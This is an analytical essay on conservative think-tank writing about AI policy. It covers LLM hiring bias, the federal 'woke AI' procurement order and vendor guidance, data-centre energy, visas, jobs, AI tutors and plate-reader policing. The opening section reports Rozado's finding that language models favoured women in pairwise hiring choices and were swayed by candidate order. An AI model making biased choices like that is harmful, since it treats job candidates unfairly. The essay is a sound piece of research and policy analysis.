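The preference for women appeared in every welcome scenario except the two medical ones. In parallel tests of ethnicity, most models showed no significant difference. When Rozado pooled the results from all the models, white candidates were chosen slightly less often, but that gap disappeared once he removed the line stating ethnicity. The order of the two people affected the choice slightly more than their sex did, which counts against using these models to choose people.

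Rozado calls the preference for women small, but it is large enough to fail the four-fifths rule that regulators apply to hiring. The models chose men 43.6% of the time and women 56.4%, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Removing the sex field raises the ratio to 0.85, which passes. The experiment is limited evidence about real employers because AI models wrote all the documents and the models had to compare candidates side by side. An earlier study that Rozado cites found results closer to parity when models assessed one résumé at a time.

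Rozado advises hiding sex and ethnicity from the model, averaging its choices over several random orders, and continuing to check results by group for "disparate treatment or impact". That last recommendation is in tension with Thierer's attack on Colorado for using a disparate-impact standard, though the two positions can be compatible because Rozado recommends an audit, not a right to sue. But a man who lost a promotion because of this bias could detect it only from statistics on many decisions, and an employer that audits itself voluntarily doesn't have to show him those statistics.

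### Rufo and the procurement order

In its 2023 statement on Rozado's first study, the Manhattan Institute worried that Biden's efforts on equity would build bias into the AI that federal agencies use. In his 2025 study, Rozado suggested that governments set standards for transparency and bias in the AI they buy. Six months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on AI procurement, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Axios reported that two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, designed the order (*Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

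In City Journal that week, Christopher Rufo described his involvement. Several weeks earlier, Sacks had asked him how to define "woke AI" and what principles would stop the government from buying it. Sacks publicly credited him, saying there was only one person to call for a definition of "woke".

Rufo argues that AI companies deliberately choose the values in their products. He thinks this is inevitable, so the only question is which values they choose. Washington can influence them because it is a very large customer. His example is Anthropic, which had published a "constitution" for its models. He writes that the document draws on the UN's declaration of human rights and on "several concepts borrowed from critical race theory", but he gives no support for the second claim, neither naming the concepts nor quoting a passage. He also writes that many people consider Anthropic's AI the most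 left-wing. The institute's own ranking, from six months earlier, had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth most neutral and no Anthropic model below thirteenth. Built In's *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* reports that Sacks later accused the company of trying to "backdoor woke AI" and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accusation inaccurate.

The procurement order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency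 can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Rufo presents *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) as a refusal to deal with companies whose models include concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but the text is milder. His list comes from the opening statement of purpose. The instructions that follow let vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). The ban on building in partisan judgements covers only intentional ones. If Rozado is right that much of the slant may enter unintentionally through training data and graders, the ban does not cover it.

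### What agencies now ask of vendors

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to get four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its training, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a government other than the federal one, which would include changes made for a state law like Colorado's.

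The guidance sets no minimum score for models. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. Vought dropped the phrase "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the word "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order.

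Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy for its contracting officers in May. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported their objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

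The GSA's final clause took effect on October 19. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, and calls for vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their models factual. But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it also gives the government new powers to run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias, though the clause caps what they pay for removing a model at 25% of the order's value.

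The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. In its October 20 memo, it kept both of Trump's principles, called compliance mandatory and supplied model contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company that sells the same model to both buyers now faces two standards.

### Free speech, vagueness and neutrality

Critics called the order vague from the start. A writer at Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked whether developers who try to prevent discrimination in hiring software would now be too "woke" for a federal contract. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* objects that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid censorship. The order's two principles can also conflict. It lists unconscious bias as a DEI concept, but psychologists study unconscious bias, so a truthful answer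 about their research would have to discuss it.

The administration's reply on free speech is that it is only choosing what the government buys. The order states that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, and companies can sell any chatbot they like to everyone else. This is a good but limited reply, since an agency that needs accurate summaries has no duty to buy a model that distorts them. Rufo's essay weakens it because he wants federal contracts to "profoundly influence" the future of the whole industry and expects developers to change the models that billions of people use. Whitaker's Playbook had left the politics of consumer chatbots to the market a year earlier. The order formally does the same, but Rufo welcomed it as a way to influence that market.

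Neutrality is the harder problem, and Rufo partly concedes this. If every model must embody some set of values, a "neutral" model does too. He wants models "aligned with America's national interests", but Americans disagree about what those interests are. Rozado's version of neutrality is easier to defend, because a model would lay out several lawful views and favour none. Officials could test for that without agreeing on a political centre, though someone would still have to decide which disputes to treat this way. Vought's guidance mentions pairs of prompts. A tester could ask for the case for gun control and the case against it, then compare the effort and tone of the two answers.

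The courts must now decide how far the federal government can go as a customer, in a dispute unrelated to DEI. Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration named it a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, a critique published by the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, called the use of that label against an American company "without precedent".

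In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and it permanently blocked the government's measures, according to *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). That ruling protects a company from punishment for its views, but it does not oblige an agency to buy a model whose answers it dislikes. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel supply-chain-risk designation under a different law, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

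## What do they say about energy, jobs, schools and policing?

Rufo's plan to shape AI through federal contracts works only if the leading models are American. In 2024, Whitaker did not assume that they would be. Some labs were considering sites in the Middle East, where energy is cheap. He wanted companies to train advanced models in the United States, where foreign spies would find them harder to steal, but he doubted that the country had enough electricity.

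### How much power would AI need?

Whitaker starts from a trend he found in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The power that one leading model needs for its training grows tenfold every two years:

| Year | Power to train one leading model | Whitaker's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
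| 2026 | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a nuclear plant |
| 2028 | 10 GW | A small state |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 25% of current American production |

By 2026 companies were building on the scale he expected. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes a Utah campus with 4 GW of gas generators, more power than the city of Austin uses. But Mark Mills, an energy analyst and contributing editor of City Journal, wrote there in May that nearly all the gigawatt-scale sites were still under construction. A site also uses power to serve customers, so its total is a poor guide to how much power one model needs.

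The later steps in Whitaker's curve look too steep. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, which Mills runs, projects that AI as a whole will require 75 to 100 GW of new generating capacity by the early 2030s. Whitaker's curve shows a single model requiring that much in 2030.

He expects substantial demand even if it falls short of his curve, so his policy doesn't depend on the curve being right. He wants more power from every source, including wind, solar, nuclear and gas, along with faster permits for data centres and lighter environmental review for fracking. His evidence that supply could keep up is weak. He cites American petroleum production, which grew 7.9% a year between 2009 and 2019, but at that rate output takes about nine years to double, while his demand curve rises tenfold in two. Petroleum also generates very little of the country's electricity.

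Trump adopted about half of this programme. He declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants that serve them. But he froze new federal approvals for wind farms and signed a tax law that phases out subsidies for wind and solar.

### Chips, China and visas

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises American chip factories. The federal money triggers environmental reviews that could delay construction by two years or more. Whitaker would exempt the factories from these reviews, remove the law's diversity provisions and steer the grants towards advanced AI chips. President Biden signed an exemption for many of the factories in October 2024, before Trump took office.

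Whitaker credits the export controls that Washington imposed in 2022 with keeping advanced chips out of China. He also wants the Commerce Department to have power over the rental of American chips through the cloud and the release of models for anyone to download. The department would not use these powers until tests showed that a model had, or could easily gain, powerful weapons capabilities.

Trump loosened the controls instead. In May 2025, his officials scrapped a Biden rule on exporting the most powerful models. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. The Playbook's notes list the H200 among the chips the controls had blocked. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Whitaker accepts a version of that argument for cloud computing, where Washington can cut a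 customer off, but Washington cannot recall a chip it has let China buy.

Trump also went against Whitaker on visas. About two-thirds of doctoral students in AI at American universities come from abroad, and most want to stay. No country's citizens may receive more than 7% of the employment-based green cards in a category, so an Indian with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years. Whitaker would exempt AI researchers from the green-card caps and their employers from the cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. He would also add security checks for people from hostile countries. In September 2025 Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. A leading lab can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up or a university may not be able to.

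### The revolt against data centres

By 2026 local opposition had become at least as serious an obstacle to building as federal rules, which Whitaker saw as the main one. In May James Meigs, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote in *Don't Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom* that roughly a third of the states had tried to limit construction. He fears that "technology naysayers" will destroy the industry before it matures. Spotlight PA (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that stalled or were blocked in the first three months of the year. New York State has passed a one-year moratorium on new construction, according to The Spectator's *Learn to stop worrying and love data centers* (2026).

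Mills gives the fuller defence of data centres. He opens with Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who wants to build on 40,000 acres of rural Utah. O'Leary says Chinese money is behind the protests. Mills does not check this claim, but he thinks it naive to think China is not stoking opposition. He adds that European foundations and billionaires gave about $39 million to a dozen American groups that oppose data centres.

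Mills cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. In Festus, Missouri, four council members who had backed a $6 billion project lost their seats in April. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* reports that residents mainly complained that nobody had consulted them. Texas avoids such fights by giving its counties little power over land use. Thierer wants Congress to limit states' power to pass AI laws in roughly the same way.

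Mills is more persuasive on water and land. He writes that a corn farm on the site of one proposed Indiana data centre would use 200 times as much water as the data centre. He expects data-centre sites to cover nearly a million acres within a few years, which he puts at 0.01% of "all farmland". That area is closer to 0.1% of American farmland, which is still a very small share.

Mills is weaker on electricity bills. He blames rising rates on utilities' switch to renewable energy, and says the giant data centres cannot be responsible because they are not running yet. But smaller ones already used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to a national laboratory's estimate cited in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes Into DeepSeek*. Unfinished ones can also raise bills, because PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia,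 buys generating capacity in advance to meet forecast demand, and customers pay for it. Fortune (2025) reports that Virginians fear they will also have to pay for the new power lines. It cites a consumer group's finding that household utility bills in Indiana rose 17.5% in a year, though this alone does not show that data centres caused the increase.

Mills warns that if politicians charge technology companies too much, the companies will build private power systems and leave everyone else to pay for the public grid. The administration has moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Its legislative framework of March 2026 covers protection for ratepayers, and Vice President JD Vance says developers must address local power supplies if they want to build.

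### Jobs

Whitaker thinks AI's effect on jobs is too uncertain to justify action yet. AI might resemble the computer, which replaced some secretaries and travel planners but helped most other workers, or it might replace human labour in much of the economy. He asks only for a yearly report from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The AI Action Plan similarly proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work.

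The magazine's writers have been more confident. Mills cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. They show no rising trend over two decades, and employers gave AI as the reason for barely 10% of layoffs in the first months of 2026. Allison Schrager, an economist at the institute, began a Bloomberg column that year by describing a class of nine- and ten-year-olds who worry that there will be no jobs when they grow up. She treats their worry as a sign of how far the "persistent narrative" of a coming collapse has spread.

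Mills has support from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Its paper *AI and the Labor Market* finds no evidence that AI has lowered wages or net employment, and argues that the building boom is creating jobs, especially blue-collar ones. It cites a December 2025 Federal Reserve forecast that investment in American data centres would reach an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026.

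National totals can hide losses among particular groups of workers, though, and a company can cut its workforce without laying anyone off. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in jobs that companies combine or never fill than in layoffs. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points, but AI may not be the main cause. AEI's *The AI Jobs 'Bloodbath' That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) cites an analysis that attributed weak job growth to immigration limits, tariffs, government budget cuts and business uncertainty. Several of these are Trump's policies, so in a report on AI and jobs, the White House would have to say how much damage they had done.

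Mills also writes that if labour-saving machines destroyed more jobs than they created, unemployment would have climbed throughout modern times, and it has not. This is a good argument against the fears of automation in the 1960s, but it does not rule out the worse of Whitaker's two possibilities, because earlier machines left people with plenty of work that no machine could do.

### Schools

The Playbook asks the Education Department for guidance on digital tutors, which Whitaker sees as a cheap option for parents outside the public school system. A City Journal essayist argues for using them in public schools. The essayist writes that only 28% of eighth-graders are proficient in maths, and that tools such as Khan Academy's chatbot Khanmigo could give every child the help that some already get at home.

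The essay mainly criticises opposition in the name of "equity". It quotes a report by the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, warning that AI could widen disparities because most of its developers are young, white and male. The essayist compares this with San Francisco's 2014 decision to put all students through the same maths courses until the end of their second year of high school. A decade later, many able students, including minority students, were unprepared for science and engineering at university.

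San Francisco's experience is a fair warning against holding back strong students, but it isn't evidence that AI tutors work. The essayist says AI has "demonstrated educational benefits" without describing a study that found them. Stanford researchers have since reviewed the evidence, and SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that the strongest results came when AI supported human tutors. The results for AI on its own were much less convincing. This especially weakens the case for Whitaker's version, since a family outside the school system is less likely to have a trained tutor.

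Trump signed an order on AI education on April 23, 2025. It created a federal task force to plan teacher training, student competitions and project funding, as Tunguz (2025) recounts in *AI Has Invaded the Classroom*. That July the Education Department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring, which is close to the guidance Whitaker had asked for.

Some conservatives think this goes too far. *Teaching to the Tech*, published by American Compass, a conservative think tank sceptical of free markets, accepts that schools should teach children about AI but objects to teaching them with it. It argues that reliance on AI is speeding up the decline of basic mental and social skills. Two of the largest school districts have also restricted students' use of AI. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on AI tools for about 600,000 children up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles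 removed generative AI from the devices it issues to students.

### Policing

City Journal's best evidence on any of these subjects is about automatic licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph each passing car, check its plate against a list of stolen vehicles and wanted drivers, and save the time and place in a database that police can search. Flock Safety alone has more than 120,000 of them across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), and people on both the left and the right want them removed.

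Charles Fain Lehman, a fellow at the institute, argues in *In Defense of Flock* that cameras can make criminal justice "both fairer and less punitive". He reasons that they help police catch criminals, which takes some offenders off the streets and deters others. The Manhattan Institute's *Surveillance City* lists the studies he relies on, in which cameras reduced crime by about 19% in Medellín, 20% in Montevideo and 25% in Stockholm's subway stations. But those studies examined ordinary surveillance cameras, not license plate readers. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* replies that such studies show the effect of a visible camera in a limited space and cannot show what a searchable record of everyone's journeys adds.

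Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, offered more direct evidence in City Journal in August 2026. They identified the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed plate reader, then compared the change in car thefts at those agencies with the change at about 1,800 others of similar size. Over the following year, thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison group. Other property crime fell much less, which makes a general drop in crime an unlikely explanation.

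A police campaign against car theft is harder to rule out. The share of thefts that police solved rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras were running. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. They mention this only as a caution about the arrests, though the same push could also have prevented some of the thefts. The improvement is also small in absolute terms. A 16% increase would raise the share of car thefts solved nationally from 8.2%, the 2023 figure, to about 9.5%.

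Cameras also help only if they work and police act on what they record. In City Journal in September, a policing scholar who studied Atlantic City's plate readers called the outcry over the technology a "moral panic". Yet the city's cameras provided only 61% of their intended hours of coverage over two years, and its police recorded 72 stops after alerts, or three a month. Detectives found the stored records more useful, particularly for identifying cars in drive-by shootings.

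Civil libertarians fear those stored records most. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists 279 incidents, many involving officers who tracked former partners. Police must usually enter a reason for a search, but nobody noticed when an officer in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly typed "la la la la".

The institute's writers want regulation rather than a ban. Lehman would delete records after 30 days, limit access, require supervisors to approve searches and punish misuse. Rafael Mangual, another contributor to City Journal, also prefers regulation. Mourtgos and Adams go further and call for mandatory outside audits, because the people who check the logs may misuse the system themselves. Milwaukee prosecutors charged one detective with running 20 improper searches; he had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the system.

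The Reason Foundation's critic favours a model bill from the Institute for Justice that would require police to get a warrant to see where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier, with exceptions for stolen vehicles and emergencies. Lehman doubts that photographs of public roads amount to a search, and asks how many cameras a city must have before a warrant becomes necessary. The bill avoids that question by basing the requirement on the age of the records. It would also preserve nearly all of the measured benefit, since Mourtgos and Adams found an effect only on car theft, which the bill exempts. Detectives on a shooting case would have to ask a judge for older records, as they already do before searching a home.

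City Journal appears to have published little on facial recognition or on AI that writes police reports. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), governments have restricted some of these tools, starting with San Francisco's 2019 ban on official use of facial recognition. In New York, two public-housing tenants' associations are suing over the police department's live access to nearly 20,000 cameras, which supports its "predictive policing".

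Heather Mac Donald takes the boldest position of the institute's fellows in *The Case for Drone Policing*. She wants police to use drones to detect crimes in progress before anyone reports them. Police already send drones to look for missing people and follow suspects, but she acknowledges that they have been reluctant to go further. In June 2025, Trump signed an order to expand drone use and simplify approvals, according to California Insider's *The Technology That Police Call a Game Changer*.

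Drones have a good record when they respond to calls. Vital City's *How Not to Use NYPD Drones* reports that they often arrive in under two minutes and have shown officers that a reported gun was really a lighter or a phone. Mac Donald's proposal is different, because a drone that looks for unreported crimes must watch people nobody suspects. Response times don't measure how many crimes such a drone would find.
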